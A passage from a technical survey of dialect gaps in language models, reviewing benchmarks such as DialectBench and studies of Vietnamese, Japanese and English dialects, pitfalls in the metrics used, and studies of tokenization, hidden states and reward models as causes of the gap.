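Ratios can also mislead when guessing earns points. On a task with two equally common labels, a drop in accuracy from 90% to 70% gives a ratio of 0.78. But guessing would score 50%, so the model has lost half its advantage over guessing.

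### DialectBench

*DIALECTBENCH* (Faisal, Ahia and colleagues, 2024) was the first broad test, and it combines existing datasets for 281 varieties and 10 tasks. It groups the varieties into 40 clusters, each usually containing one well-resourced variety and its relatives. The clusters mix dialects with closely related languages because the team did not want to decide which varieties were dialects and which were languages. The team tested XLM-R and mBERT, an older multilingual encoder from Google, on nearly all the tasks, and the language model Mistral 7B on sentiment and question answering.

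Each task covers far fewer than 281 varieties. The topic classification and inference (whether one sentence follows from another) tests cover 38 varieties each, and the sentiment test covers nine, all Arabic. None of the three includes Bavarian or Swiss German. The "High German" cluster in the topic test consists of Luxembourgish and Limburgish, with Luxembourgish treated as the standard variety, so the gap within that cluster does not show how well models handle German dialects.

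The table gives F1 scores for four of the clusters. The team trained the topic classification models on the standard variety listed first in each cluster, and the natural language inference models on English.

| Variety | Topic, mBERT | Topic, XLM-R | Inference, XLM-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Arabic | 86.7 | 82.3 | 73.9 |
| Najdi Arabic (central Saudi Arabia) | 87.4 | 83.3 | 68.9 |
| Egyptian Arabic | 84.4 | 81.0 | 65.7 |
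| Tunisian Arabic | 84.0 | 77.3 | 50.2 |
| Italian | 86.7 | 85.8 | 78.2 |
| Sicilian | 72.7 | 59.5 | 55.8 |
| Norwegian Bokmål | 83.8 | 84.1 | 79.5 |
| Nynorsk | 89.2 | 79.1 | 71.1 |
| Chinese, simplified characters | 88.9 | 89.2 | 72.6 |
| Cantonese | 88.7 | 87.6 | 67.4 |

(The published topic table has a second pair of columns, headed "acc". These must hold the results after training on English, since no other reading reproduces the paper's own gap figures.)

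In topic classification, Sicilian has a large gap with both models, while Cantonese has almost none with mBERT. Although the training examples were in Bokmål, mBERT did better on Nynorsk than on Bokmål. XLM-R did five points worse on Nynorsk. mBERT's pre-training data included Nynorsk, whereas CC-100, which was used to pre-train XLM-R, has no entry for it, so one would expect this result if giving a variety its own label helps.

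This is only one comparison, though, and XLM-R's scores in DialectBench are not very reliable. Faisal and colleagues used the same training settings for every language within a task, and report that some XLM-R models failed to learn as a result. XLM-R scored 68.2 on Northern Kurdish after training on topic examples in English, but only 5.7 after training on examples in Central Kurdish, which is much closer. Adjusting the settings for each language would probably have prevented this.

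The gaps are wider on inference. With XLM-R, Tunisian Arabic scores 5 points below Standard Arabic on topic classification but 24 points below on inference. This may be partly because a model can identify a sentence's topic from a few nouns but can get an inference wrong by misreading a single negation. Translation errors may also contribute. Faisal and colleagues made the inference test by machine-translating English sentences, so any errors in the Tunisian text count as part of the dialect gap and make it look too large.

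The gap can also depend on the training language. XLM-R's topic gap for Egyptian Arabic was 7.6 points after training on English, but only 1.2 after training on Standard Arabic. For Sicilian it was about 25 points either way. A gap measured after training on English may therefore be much larger than one measured after training on the nearest standard variety.

The sentiment results can't be used to measure a dialect gap because each variety has its own dataset. XLM-R's accuracy was 94.6% on Tunisian Arabic, 84.0% on Standard Arabic, 69.0% on Egyptian and 58.9% on South Levantine. Tunisian had the highest accuracy for sentiment but the lowest for inference. The differences in sentiment accuracy more likely come from the difficulty of the datasets than from the varieties, since some datasets have only positive and negative labels while others include neutral texts.

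Mistral 7B, given a few worked examples in English and no further training, scored 73.3 on Tunisian, 65.7 on Standard Arabic, 50.0 on Egyptian and 0.0 on South Levantine. Even random answers would get some texts right, so the software probably failed to match the model's South Levantine answers to the labels.

#### When the standard score is close to zero

DialectBench reports the gap as a share of the standard score:

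gap = (standard score − dialect score) / standard score

The dialect gap equals 1 minus the ratio of the dialect score to the standard score, so it can become extreme when the standard score is very low. On a test of finding names in text, Faisal and colleagues treated Lower Sorbian as the standard variety but trained the models on Upper Sorbian, a close relative. The mBERT model scored 3.0 on Lower Sorbian and 38.2 on Upper Sorbian, which gives a published gap of −1,163%. That one cluster pulled the average over all clusters down to −28.6%. A negative average would normally mean that models generally did better on the less-resourced varieties, but without Sorbian the average would be positive.

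### Arabic dialect files that overlap with the standard

A simpler explanation for the missing topic gap for Najdi Arabic is that its test file overlaps substantially with Modern Standard Arabic. The topic test uses SIB-200, which adds topic labels to sentences from FLORES, the translation collection behind FLORES+. Srivastava and Chiang (2026), in *Different Perturbations, Different Mechanisms*, pass on a warning from Laurie Burchell of Common Crawl that the Najdi, Mesopotamian and Ta'izzi-Adeni (Yemeni) files in both collections have this overlap.

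Testing a model on one of these files largely repeats the Standard Arabic test, which makes the average dialect gap look smaller than it is. The DialectBench scores give a rough idea of how much smaller.

| Average topic gap for Arabic dialects | mBERT | XLM-R |
|---|---|---|
| All eight dialects | 2.5 points | 2.1 points |
| Without the three overlapping files | 3.7 points | 3.1 points |

The gap grows by about half but is still much smaller than the gap for Sicilian. Srivastava and Chiang found a similar effect with a different model, whose average accuracy on the dialects was one to two points lower when they left out the three files.

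In tests of language identification, the overlap instead makes identifiers look worse than they are, because the answer "Standard Arabic" counts as an error for a Najdi sentence that is valid in both varieties.

### Large language models and Vietnamese dialects

Faisal and Anastasopoulos (2025), in *Testing the Boundaries of LLMs*, turned from encoders to the large language models behind chatbots. According to *GRDD+* (2025), which presents a dataset of Greek dialects, their results point to the models' weaknesses in identifying dialects and labelling parts of speech. Faisal and Anastasopoulos also found that small changes to a prompt could greatly change the scores.

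Tran and colleagues ran a more controlled test. They took 400 texts from existing Vietnamese datasets, 100 for each of four tasks: emotion recognition, inference, finding the answer to a question in a passage, and answering multiple-choice questions. People from six dialect regions rewrote each text in their own variety, which produced 2,400 dialect versions. They changed only the part that a user might type, such as the question, and left the passage in Standard Vietnamese.

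The ten models included three sizes of Qwen2.5, two models adapted to Vietnamese or Southeast Asian languages, and GPT-4o. Their average score fell by 2.82 points on the dialect versions, but the drop varied widely by region. The last column compares the perplexity of the dialect text with that of the standard text, as measured by the smallest Qwen2.5 model.

| Region | Average gap (points) | Perplexity ratio, dialect to standard |
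|---|---|---|
| Northern | −0.42 | 0.93 |
| Southern | 1.81 | 1.49 |
| Thanh Hoa | 2.23 | 1.91 |
| Da Nang to Binh Thuan | 2.44 | 1.90 |
| Nghe An and Ha Tinh | 4.73 | 2.73 |
| Quang Binh to Hue | 6.17 | 3.33 |

Written Standard Vietnamese is closest to the northern variety, so it makes sense that the northern versions caused no loss. Across dialects, the gap rises almost in step with perplexity, but this pattern doesn't hold across tasks. Inference had a higher perplexity ratio than multiple choice (2.24 against 1.44) but a smaller gap (1.45 points against 2.55). Perplexity may therefore help predict which dialects will be difficult, but it is a poor predictor of which tasks will have larger gaps.

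The gap was largest for finding answers in a passage, at 5.21 points on average. Tran and colleagues suggest that the models had trouble connecting a dialect question with a passage in the standard variety. Dialect speakers would often ask about standard text, since most reference material is written in it.

The next table shows five of the models on the hardest dialect group, from Quang Binh to Hue.

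| Model | Standard | Dialect | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 77.8 | 75.9 | 1.9 | 0.98 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 66.9 | 61.3 | 5.6 | 0.92 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 66.8 | 56.4 | 10.4 | 0.84 |
| Vistral 7B | 51.3 | 47.9 | 3.4 | 0.93 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 41.0 | 31.8 | 9.2 | 0.78 |

The smallest Qwen model looks more robust than the 3B version by the difference between standard and dialect scores but less robust by their ratio, so the choice of measure can change the ranking of real models too. Vistral, which its developers adapted to Vietnamese, has a small gap partly because its standard scores were already low. It scored 19% on inference in the standard variety, where guessing among three labels would get about 33%. The smallest Qwen model's gap on inference is zero only because it could not do the task, scoring exactly 33% in the standard variety and in all six dialects.

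Across the four central groups, the average gap was 3.9 points and the harmful-flip rate was 6.5%. The two figures are not strictly comparable because the flip count uses a stricter rule for answers found in a passage. Still, the difference suggests that dialect wording changed more answers than the average gap shows.

#### How far to trust the Vietnamese gap

With 100 texts per task, one text is worth a full point, so small differences between two models on a single task mean little. Three features of the test probably make the gap too large:

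- Tran and colleagues used a list of dialect words to pick texts that would change a lot in dialect. Everyday messages contain fewer such words.
- Reviewers judged that 6.5% of the rewrites had lost the original meaning and that another 21.4% had preserved it only partly. If some of these stayed in the final set, a model could get the "wrong" answer after reading the text correctly.
- The standard texts come from public datasets, which the models may have seen in training along with the answers. The rewrites are new.

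The reviewers also considered only 58.4% of the rewrites fully authentic. If the others were too close to the standard variety, the measured gap between standard and dialect text would be too small.

The only proprietary model tested was GPT-4o, in a version from August 2024, and far stronger models have appeared since. Its average gap over the six regions was about one point, so a current model might have hardly any gap on these tasks. Harder questions could still reveal a gap, as reasoning problems in African American Language did. Robinson, Abdelmoneim, Kantharuban and colleagues (2026), who organized the first shared task on modelling Arabic dialects, write that language models still work best for speakers of standard varieties.

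### Japanese dialects and the choice of score

Mizumoto and colleagues tested four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on 20 Japanese dialects. One was Llama 3.1, trained mainly on English, and the other three were designed for Japanese. The task was translation into English rather than classification. They argue that a chatbot can give a sensible reply without understanding a dialect word. If someone writes "I ate *xxx* today", the model can answer "Was it good?" whatever *xxx* means, but a translation has to include the word.

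The same problem affects classification. A model can correctly label a request "set alarm" because it recognizes the word for "alarm", even if it misunderstands the rest. A small gap between standard and dialect scores on intent or topic classification is therefore weak evidence that a model understands the dialect.

The dialect speakers worked from one of two sets of standard Japanese sentences. Mizumoto and colleagues scored every translation with BLEU, which counts word sequences shared with a reference translation, and with BLEURT, which uses a trained model to estimate how similar the meanings are. The table shows the ratio of dialect scores to standard scores for written input.

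| Model | BLEU, set 1 | BLEU, set 2 | BLEURT, set 1 | BLEURT, set 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| LLM-jp 7.2B | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| Sarashina 3B | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Swallow 8B | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.96 | 0.90 |

Llama's BLEU score dropped by about 27% on the second set, while its BLEURT score for the same translations dropped by about 10%. BLEU penalizes correct translations that use different words, while BLEURT can give a bad translation a fairly high score, which keeps its ratios close to 1. Ratios make it easier to compare models on the same metric, but they aren't comparable across metrics.

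All four models did worse on the dialects on every score the team used. The three Japanese models were only slightly more robust than Llama, even though two of them clearly beat it on standard sentences in both sets. Skill in the standard variety evidently only partly carried over to the dialects.

The reference translations favor standard Japanese because GPT-4o produced them from the standard sentences, not the dialect versions. If a speaker changed the meaning slightly in the dialect version, a faithful translation of it would lose points, which would make the gap between standard and dialect scores look larger.

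### Perplexity as a test without labels

Labelled pairs are expensive, and few dialects have them. *Pre-Trained Language Models Represent Some Geographic Populations Better Than Others* (Dunn, Adams and Tayyar Madabushi, 2024) needs no labels because it measures models' perplexity on English tweets from areas around 927 airports in 130 countries.

They had to keep differences in subject from looking like differences in dialect. They therefore chose 250 common words, such as "money", "school" and "amazing", and built small collections that each contained one tweet for every word. This gave 86,186 collections of about 3,900 words each. They then calculated the perplexity of each collection under six models, three from Facebook's OPT series and three from the BLOOM series, and standardized the results:

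z = (perplexity of the collection − mean perplexity) / standard deviation

A negative score means that a model predicts the tweets better than average.

| Country | OPT 2.7B | BLOOM 3B |
|---|---|---|
| United States | −1.17 | −1.01 |
| United Kingdom | −0.84 | −0.89 |
| Australia | −0.23 | −0.34 |
| Nigeria | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| Pakistan | 0.11 | 0.90 |
| India | 1.06 | 1.13 |
| Malaysia | 1.38 | 1.16 |
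| Philippines | 1.01 | 1.52 |

Both models fit English from the United States and Britain well and English from much of South and Southeast Asia poorly. The fit for India is more than two standard deviations from the fit for the United States in both models. National averages hide local differences, which are much larger within India (a standard deviation of 1.29 between places) than within Britain (0.19).

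The pattern is unlikely to be due to the particular tweets the team collected. The team compared tweets from two periods for 153 places with plenty of data, and found a significant difference in only five places with OPT and four with BLOOM. OPT and BLOOM models were trained on different data, yet their scores were strongly correlated, except for the smallest BLOOM model.

The cause is less clear. Neither a country's population nor its wealth predicted how well the models fit its English, and the amount of air travel did not predict the fit for individual places. The amount of training text from each country is an obvious possible cause, but Dunn and colleagues could not check this because nobody had published those figures.

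Perplexity also depends on things other than dialect. A tweet about a politician in Manila may have high perplexity because of the name, even if its grammar and spelling would look normal in Chicago. Dunn and colleagues acknowledge that their scores mix knowledge of language with knowledge of the world, which probably makes the gap in language alone look too large. As in Dunn's study of web corpora, the language identifiers used to select the tweets may have filtered out some written in dialect, which would make the gap look too small.

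Perplexity scores also don't show how many errors a classifier would make, as the Vietnamese tasks showed. The perplexity method is most useful for deciding which countries' text to examine. A team that can afford labelled data for only three countries could start with those where the model fits the text worst.

### Translated sentences

The tweets are authentic but do not match from country to country. Most benchmarks instead use translated pairs, which match but may not be authentic. The survey *Culturally Aware and Adapted NLP* (2024) found that most dialect datasets consist of translations between a dialect and the standard, or of dialect text rewritten in the standard.

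Test sets translated from standard text are likely to understate the gap between a model's performance on standard and dialect text, because translators tend to keep the standard word order and any words that also exist in the dialect. Someone writing to a friend in Bavarian has no standard German sentence to copy. FLORES sentences also come from Wikimedia sites and contain many names and technical terms that hardly change between varieties, which narrows the measured gap further. *DialectalArabicMMLU* (2025) warns more generally that translated benchmarks often hide how well a model knows a language such as Arabic.

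The size of this bias is hard to measure because that would require natural and translated dialect texts with the same subjects, labels and difficulty. Some translations also bias results in the opposite direction. The Vietnamese rewrites probably do, because the team chose sentences with many words that would change.

Translating dialect text from another language can reduce the influence of the standard variety. For a Norwegian benchmark, ten people who regularly write in dialect translated requests to a digital assistant directly from English. Scherrer, van der Goot and Mæhlum (2025) used the benchmark in a competition, described in *Findings of the VarDial Evaluation Campaign 2025*. Their baseline, an mBERT model trained on English requests, correctly identified the intent of 84.2% of the test sentences, and the best team reached 98.0%. These figures combine the dialects with Bokmål,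 so they do not measure the gap between them, but they show that intent accuracy can be high on a test set that includes written dialect.

### Unsettled spelling

The Norwegian benchmark also avoids relying on one person's spelling. When a single translator writes all the dialect text in a test, the measured gap between standard and dialect scores depends on that person's habits. The gap will be too small for speakers who write as they pronounce if the translator keeps close to standard spelling, and too large for more conventional writers if the translator marks every local sound.

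Testing on dialect text from only one writer makes the result look more certain than it is. If a model has an accuracy of 60% on one writer's Bavarian, it might have 50% or 70% on another's. The usual margin of error does not include this variation. It reflects only the number of sentences, so adding more sentences by the same writer would narrow the margin without accounting for differences between writers.

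Using several writers does not guarantee variety, however. Only 4,477 of the 5,500 sentences in the Norwegian test set were distinct, ignoring capitalization. Some requests were already duplicated in the English original, and sometimes several writers produced exactly the same sentence. Counting every duplicate gives extra weight to short, common requests, which are probably easier than average. Scherrer and colleagues kept the duplicates when scoring intents so that the results would be comparable with earlier ones.

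### Prompt wording

The choice of prompt affects only tests of models that answer in words, but there the effect can be large. For example, a team might try ten prompts on Standard German and use the best one for Bavarian as well, when another prompt might have worked better for Bavarian. If so, the measured gap between the two varieties will be larger than if the team had chosen the best prompt for each. The larger gap may still be the right figure for a product whose developers test it only in the standard variety.

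A bad prompt can have the opposite effect, because a model that misunderstands the task will do poorly on both varieties.

Robinson, Abdelmoneim and colleagues (2025) tested language models on dialectal Arabic in *AL-QASIDA*. Their analysis suggests that post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into an assistant, can add a bias against dialect, and that a few examples in the prompt can overcome it. A benchmark without such examples may therefore report a gap between standard and dialect text that users could partly close by adding them.

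Srivastava and Chiang avoided prompts by training a small classifier on an unchanged language model's internal representations of standard text, then testing the classifier on dialect text. This removes the effect of prompt wording and badly formatted answers, but it only measures whether the model contains the information needed for the task. A chatbot with the same information may still answer a dialect speaker incorrectly.

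## Studies of tokenization and learned representations as causes

Benchmarks measure how much worse a model does on a dialect than on the standard variety, but they don't show why. The model may have seen too little text in the dialect, its tokenizer may split dialect words into unhelpful pieces, or it may have learned patterns that only fit standard wording. Some researchers compare many languages to see which factors correlate with low scores. Others change one part of a model and see whether the gap shrinks.

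### Wealth, population and similarity to the standard

*Quantifying the Dialect Gap and its Correlates Across Languages* (Kantharuban, Vulić and Korhonen, 2023) was the first broad comparison of possible causes. It tested machine translation on 30 dialects and speech recognition on 33, in each case from seven languages, with systems from Google, Meta, OpenAI and the University of Helsinki. It did not test text classifiers.

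They compared each dialect's score with that of a better-served variety of the same language, then correlated the result with several social and linguistic factors. In the table, a positive figure means that systems did better on dialects with more of that factor, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant correlation. (The original speech figures refer to errors, so the table reverses their signs.)

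| Factor | Translation into the dialect | Translation out of the dialect | Speech, multilingual systems | Speech, single-language systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| GDP per person | 0.16 | 0.31* | −0.44* | −0.16 |
| Population | 0.04 | −0.13 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| Health, education and living standards (HDI) | −0.06 | −0.03 | −0.23 | −0.09 |
| Similar vocabulary | 0.48* | 0.69* | 0.70* | 0.57* |
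| Similar vowels | – | – | 0.49* | 0.63* |

Similar vocabulary correlated with better results in every case. Wealth per person correlated with better translation into English but worse speech recognition, and population did not correlate significantly with any of the results. The economic figures are crude because governments publish them for whole countries, so Kantharuban and colleagues had to leave out some minorities within a country, such as speakers of Kven Finnish.

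The link between shared vocabulary and translation scores may be partly an artefact when a system translates into a dialect. Such systems tend to produce the standard variety even when the user wants the dialect, and BLEU counts every word that the two varieties share as a match. A system can therefore score well on a dialect close to the standard without having learned anything about that dialect.

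Kantharuban and colleagues also fine-tuned two translation systems on thirty amounts of dialect text. Translation of Vernacular Malay improved quickly in Helsinki's OpusMT but hardly at all in Meta's NLLB. Adding Low German text helped OpusMT translate from Low German into English, but not from English into Low German. More dialect text can therefore narrow the gap, but the amount needed depends on the system, the task and the dialect.

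They argue that more training data of the usual kind widens the gap. For example, Google's translation system did better on Mandarin overall than the other two systems but had a larger gap between Mandarin varieties. However, the three systems differ in many ways besides their training data, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the data.

In *Tokenization and Representation Biases in Multilingual Models on Dialectal NLP Tasks*, Kanjirangat, Samardžić and colleagues (2025) say they studied the models themselves because social and economic factors have inconsistent effects. They used two measures, one for the tokenizer and one for the model's predictions.

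### Tokenization parity and information parity

Tokenization parity compares how many tokens a tokenizer needs for the same content in two languages. If |t(s)| is the number of tokens in sentence s, then for a sentence in language A and its translation in language B:

tokenization parity = |t(s_A)| / |t(s_B)|

A text's token count is usually compared with that of its English version. With mBERT's tokenizer, a German text takes 1.26 times as many tokens as the English, and a text in Kannada, a language of southern India with its own script, takes 2.19 times as many. The extra tokens make the Kannada text slower and more expensive to process.

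The measure reflects the number of tokens but not whether they are useful. In the invented split of the request about Stephanie, Standard German takes 9 tokens and Bavarian 10, a ratio of only 1.11, but the Bavarian tokens include the misleading *zum* and the meaningless "ru" and "afa".

Information parity compares how well a model predicts the same content in English and in another language L:

information parity = −ln p(English text) / −ln p(text in L)

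p is the probability the model gives to the whole text, so the numerator and denominator each add up how hard every token is for the model to predict. A figure below 1 means the version in L is harder to predict. The invented example below shows why using totals matters.

| Version | Tokens | Surprise per token | Total surprise | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 10 | 3 | 30 | 20 |
| Dialect | 20 | 2 | 40 | 7 |

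The dialect version is harder overall, as its information parity of 30/40 = 0.75 indicates. Its perplexity is lower only because the tokenizer cuts it into more pieces, each easier to guess. Like the perplexity formula, information parity works only for decoders, so there is no figure for mBERT.

### Correlations across languages

Kanjirangat and colleagues calculated both measures on translated sentences from FLORES and compared them with results on three tasks: dialect identification, topic classification, and finding the answer to a question in a passage. They fine-tuned mBERT and two small decoders, Phi-3.5-mini and Llama 3.2 3B. For dialect identification, they also fine-tuned encoders made for particular languages, such as MARBERT for Arabic. The table gives F1 scores for dialect identification.

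| Varieties | Labels | Language-specific encoder | mBERT | Phi-3.5 | Llama 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 18 | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.26 |
| Swiss German | 4 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| Hindi and close relatives | 5 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.32 |
| French | 4 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.35 |
| Spanish | 2 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.40 | 0.79 |

MARBERT scores much higher than mBERT, but the two models have different tokenizers and training data, so the scores can't show which of these caused the gap.

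The next table shows how scores on each task correlate with the two measures. The correlations with tokenization parity should be negative if splitting text into more tokens hurts performance, and those with information parity should be positive if good prediction helps.

| Task | Tokenization parity: mBERT | Tokenization parity: Phi-3.5 | Tokenization parity: Llama 3.2 | Information parity: Phi-3.5 | Information parity: Llama 3.2 |
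|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic classification | −0.61 | −0.68 | −0.72 | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| Finding answers | −0.94 | −0.83 | −0.53 | 0.62 | 0.10 |
| Dialect identification | 0.48 | 0.64 | −0.38 | −0.41 | 0.27 |

The topic and question-answering results go in the expected direction, but they are weak evidence about dialects. The topic test covered 29 languages, such as English, Finnish and Kannada, and no dialects in the sense used here. Kannada has less training text than English and is also split into more tokens, and a simple correlation cannot separate the effects of the two.

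Grouping the languages by script and amount of data removes some of that problem. The correlation stayed negative in all four groups for mBERT but was positive in three of them for Phi-3.5, including 0.87 among well-resourced languages in Latin script. Llama's topic results mean very little because its F1 was 0.05 on English and at most 0.17 on any language, about what random guessing among seven topics would give. The training and test prompts were worded differently, which may have contributed to the low scores.

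The correlation of −0.94 for finding answers depends heavily on Korean. mBERT scored about 0.10 on two Korean varieties and between 0.64 and 0.78 on the other 22 varieties. That difference accounts for about 96% of the variation in mBERT's scores. Llama 3.2 scored above 0.41 on Korean despite doing far worse than mBERT on every other language, so mBERT probably had a problem specific to Korean. Among the Arabic varieties, mBERT's scores differed by just over one point.

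Kanjirangat and colleagues also looked at how Llama splits Arabic and Hindi. Its output was full of accented Latin letters, which they interpret as the tokenizer mistaking Arabic characters for Latin ones. This is probably a misreading, because tokenizers of this type work on bytes, and the Latin letters are only symbols used to display them. Arabic and Hindi are still at a disadvantage, because each letter takes up several bytes and the tokenizer has to use more of its vocabulary to join them.

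### Why fragments might help to identify a dialect

For dialect identification, the relationships were reversed in mBERT and Phi-3.5, the two models that had learned the task best overall. Both did better on languages that their tokenizers split into more pieces, and Phi-3.5 did worse on languages with higher information parity.

Kanjirangat and colleagues suggest that small pieces preserve the spellings and endings in which dialects differ. A classifier can label a request containing *ozumruafa* ("to call") as Bavarian without using the word's meaning, once it has learned that "afa" is common in Bavarian and rare in Standard German. The fastText identifiers rely on the same kind of clue. By contrast, a model that represents the Bavarian and German requests almost identically would be well suited to sorting them by purpose but have little basis for distinguishing Bavarian from German.

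The correlations barely support this explanation, though it is plausible. They rest on only five datasets, so a correlation of 0.64 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.56 to 0.97, and even its direction is uncertain. The datasets also had between 2 and 18 labels, and the number of labels affects F1 regardless of the tokenizer. Kanjirangat and colleagues measured parity on FLORES sentences, which are mostly in standard varieties, so they didn't check whether dialect texts split into more fragments were easier to identify.

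A more controlled comparison only partly supports the fragment explanation. *Tokenization is Sensitive to Language Variation* (Wegmann, Nguyen and Jurgens, 2025) compared BERT models with different tokenizers on tasks that require ignoring differences in dialect and spelling and on tasks that require noticing them. The best tokenizer settings differed between the two kinds of task, as the explanation would predict. But the tasks that required noticing variation benefited from a larger vocabulary, which normally produces fewer fragments. A token for a whole dialect word may be an even better clue than its fragments.

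The choice of pre-tokenizer, which splits text into chunks before the tokenizer forms tokens, had the greatest effect. Parity does not measure this choice directly, and two tokenizers could have the same average token count but split text quite differently.

### Recent models and African American Language

Newer models still show the gap that these studies try to explain. In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang (2026) tested eight models on 1,200 reasoning problems, each written in both standard American English and African American Language. The problems come from ReDial, a benchmark that covers algorithms, logic, mathematics and planning. The table gives accuracy for six of the models when they reasoned step by step.

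| Model | Standard | African American Language | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 91.1 | 88.0 | 3.1 |
| GPT-5.5 Mini | 90.1 | 86.7 | 3.4 |
| Qwen 3, larger model | 92.3 | 87.9 | 4.4 |
| Llama 3 70B | 73.7 | 69.3 | 4.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 66.7 | 65.1 | 1.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 55.9 | 50.2 | 5.7 |

All eight models did worse on the dialect, with or without step-by-step reasoning. Reasoning raised the scores but did not close the gap, which averaged 3.5 points with reasoning and 3.3 without.

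Some of the gap could come from the rewriting. Yang used another model to check that standard and dialect texts had similar meanings, but ran the check on two collections of paired texts other than ReDial. The check would also miss small changes, such as dropping "at least" from a mathematics problem, which can change the right answer while leaving the two texts similar.

### Reading text one character at a time

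Yang then tested the tokenizer's role directly. A tokenizer may keep "building" as one token but split the spelling "buildin'" into "build", "in" and an apostrophe. If such splits cause the errors, the gap should shrink when both versions are split into single characters. The test requires no retraining because the vocabulary already contains single characters, and earlier work had found that models can often process text in this form.

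Yang tried this on nine Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. The accuracy gap widened in five and narrowed in four, with no significant change overall.

Yang also measured entropy, which is the model's uncertainty about the next token:

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ

It is zero if the model gives one token a probability of 1, and high if it spreads the probability over many tokens. Average entropy was higher for the dialect version in 93% of pairs, whether the model read ordinary tokens or characters. (The paper's introduction reports that characters narrowed this gap, but its detailed results describe no consistent narrowing.)

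Other results from the same paper also suggest that token counts matter less than expected. Yang used a program that applies rules to rewrite standard English into five other varieties. The Indian and Singaporean versions took slightly fewer tokens than the standard, while the African American Language version took more. Yet perplexity was about 4.0 times that of the standard text for the Indian version and 4.9 times for the Singaporean version, compared with 3.1 times for African American Language. If token count were the main difficulty, the Indian and Singaporean versions should have had lower perplexity than the African American Language version. The program may exaggerate dialect features, so the exact ratios are unreliable.

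Yang also points out that the token counts loosely follow the incomes of the groups who speak these varieties in the United States. This could easily be a coincidence, since there are only five varieties, all produced by a program. Kantharuban and colleagues found no consistent link with wealth in their broader comparison.

#### What the character test rules out

The character test is stronger evidence than the correlations because it changes only the tokenization and keeps the model and the problems the same. Its result makes it unlikely that bad token splits at inference cause most of the English gap.

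Yang's experiments do not entirely rule out the tokenizer as a cause, because all nine models had learned English from ordinary tokens. If a model saw "buildin'" in pieces throughout its training and never properly connected it with "building", spelling the word out later would not repair that. Yang trained no models and acknowledges that the experiments can't identify when in training the disparity arises.

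English is also a mild case of dialect differences in tokenization. In a set of tweets paired with standard rewrites, African American Language needed only 0.07 more tokens per word on average, because most of its spelling is the same. In their study of continued pre-training, Srivastava and Chiang describe the German dialects they test as differing from the standard largely in spelling. The way a tokenizer splits words could matter much more for these dialects, and a character-level test on Bavarian requests would be a useful next step.

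The two studies are therefore compatible. Languages with poor token counts can have low scores, as Kanjirangat and colleagues found, even if changing the tokens of an already trained English model makes no difference. A lack of training text might explain the correlations they found, since it would cause both poor token counts and low scores.

### Gradients, hidden states and reward models

If the tokenizer does not fully explain the problem, part of it must come from what the model has learned. Yang looked for evidence of this at several stages.

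#### Gradients

During training, a program calculates how each parameter should change to make the model predict a document better. This list of changes is the gradient. For a document x with an average prediction error of ℓ(x), it is

g(x) = ∇ℓ(x)

and the similarity of two gradients is the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = g(x) · g(y) / (‖g(x)‖ ‖g(y)‖)

A value of 1 means both documents would push the model in the same direction. Yang compared standard ReDial problems with several alternatives in nine models that had not been tuned as assistants.

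| Text compared with a standard problem | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| A different standard problem | 0.57 |
| The same problem, 5% of characters swapped | 0.50 |
| The same problem, 5% extra characters inserted | 0.47 |
| The same problem, 15% of characters deleted | 0.36 |
| The same problem in African American Language | 0.35 |
| The same problem with random capitals | 0.34 |
| The same problem with alternating capitals | 0.29 |

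Training on the dialect version of a problem would change the model less like the standard English version does than training on an unrelated standard English problem would. Yang concludes that dialect text is harder for models to learn from. The prediction errors partly support this conclusion, as they were higher for the dialect in all nine models, by an average of 0.56 per token, or about 75% higher perplexity.

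The gradient similarities are harder to interpret because they may mainly reflect spelling and style, which two standard-variety problems from the same benchmark share even when their content differs. Text in random capitals has a similarity of 0.34, even though the capitals don't change its meaning. It would help to know how similar the gradients of two unrelated dialect problems are. If that figure were also high, the model would be learning about the dialect as well as the problem, as it should when trained on dialect text.

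Gradient similarity also did not predict which dialect problems the models got wrong. Across all the models, its correlation with answering both versions of a problem correctly was −0.01. Yang takes this as evidence that the difference in gradients is not confined to difficult problems.

#### Hidden states

Hidden states are the lists of numbers that a model computes from a text at each of its layers. Yang trained a simple classifier on them to identify whether a problem was in standard English or African American Language. The classifier was right at least 99% of the time when the text was split into ordinary tokens and between 86% and 99.6% when it was split into characters, compared with 50% for guessing.

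The models therefore retain information about dialect without the usual tokens, but this need not reduce their performance. Dialect identification depends on this information, and a model could store it and still perform equally well on both versions.

A comparison with other kinds of altered text casts more doubt on hidden states as an explanation, because it shows that a small distance between representations does not guarantee equal accuracy. At the last layer, dialect texts were closer to their standard versions than almost all the noisy or translated texts were. But accuracy on the reasoning problems fell by 3.09 points for African American Language and by only 0.04 to 1.23 points for the other changes.

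#### Reward models

A reward model scores possible answers, and developers use the scores to train an assistant. Yang gave ten reward models the same problem in both varieties, followed by the same correct answer, and calculated

Δr = score with the standard problem − score with the dialect problem

The difference was statistically significant in eight of the ten, with five favouring the standard and three the dialect. Its direction also varied by subject, favouring the standard in algorithm problems (+0.43) and the dialect in planning problems (−0.14). All the effects were small.

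These differences may have little influence on training, because developers usually compare several answers to the same prompt. If every answer to a dialect problem loses 0.4 points, their ranking doesn't change. A test for bias that affects training would have to check whether a reward model selects worse answers when the problem is in dialect.

Yang did hold the prompt constant in another test, which asked for a one-word answer naming the greatest thing ever. Tokens found only in dialect texts, such as "wanna" and "lil", scored higher on average than tokens found only in standard texts, such as "Calculate" and "regardless". These words differ in much more than dialect as answers to that question, so the result is weak evidence of a preference for dialect. Still, neither test showed the consistent penalty for dialect that would make reward models an obvious cause of the gap.

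### Models trained with different tokenizers
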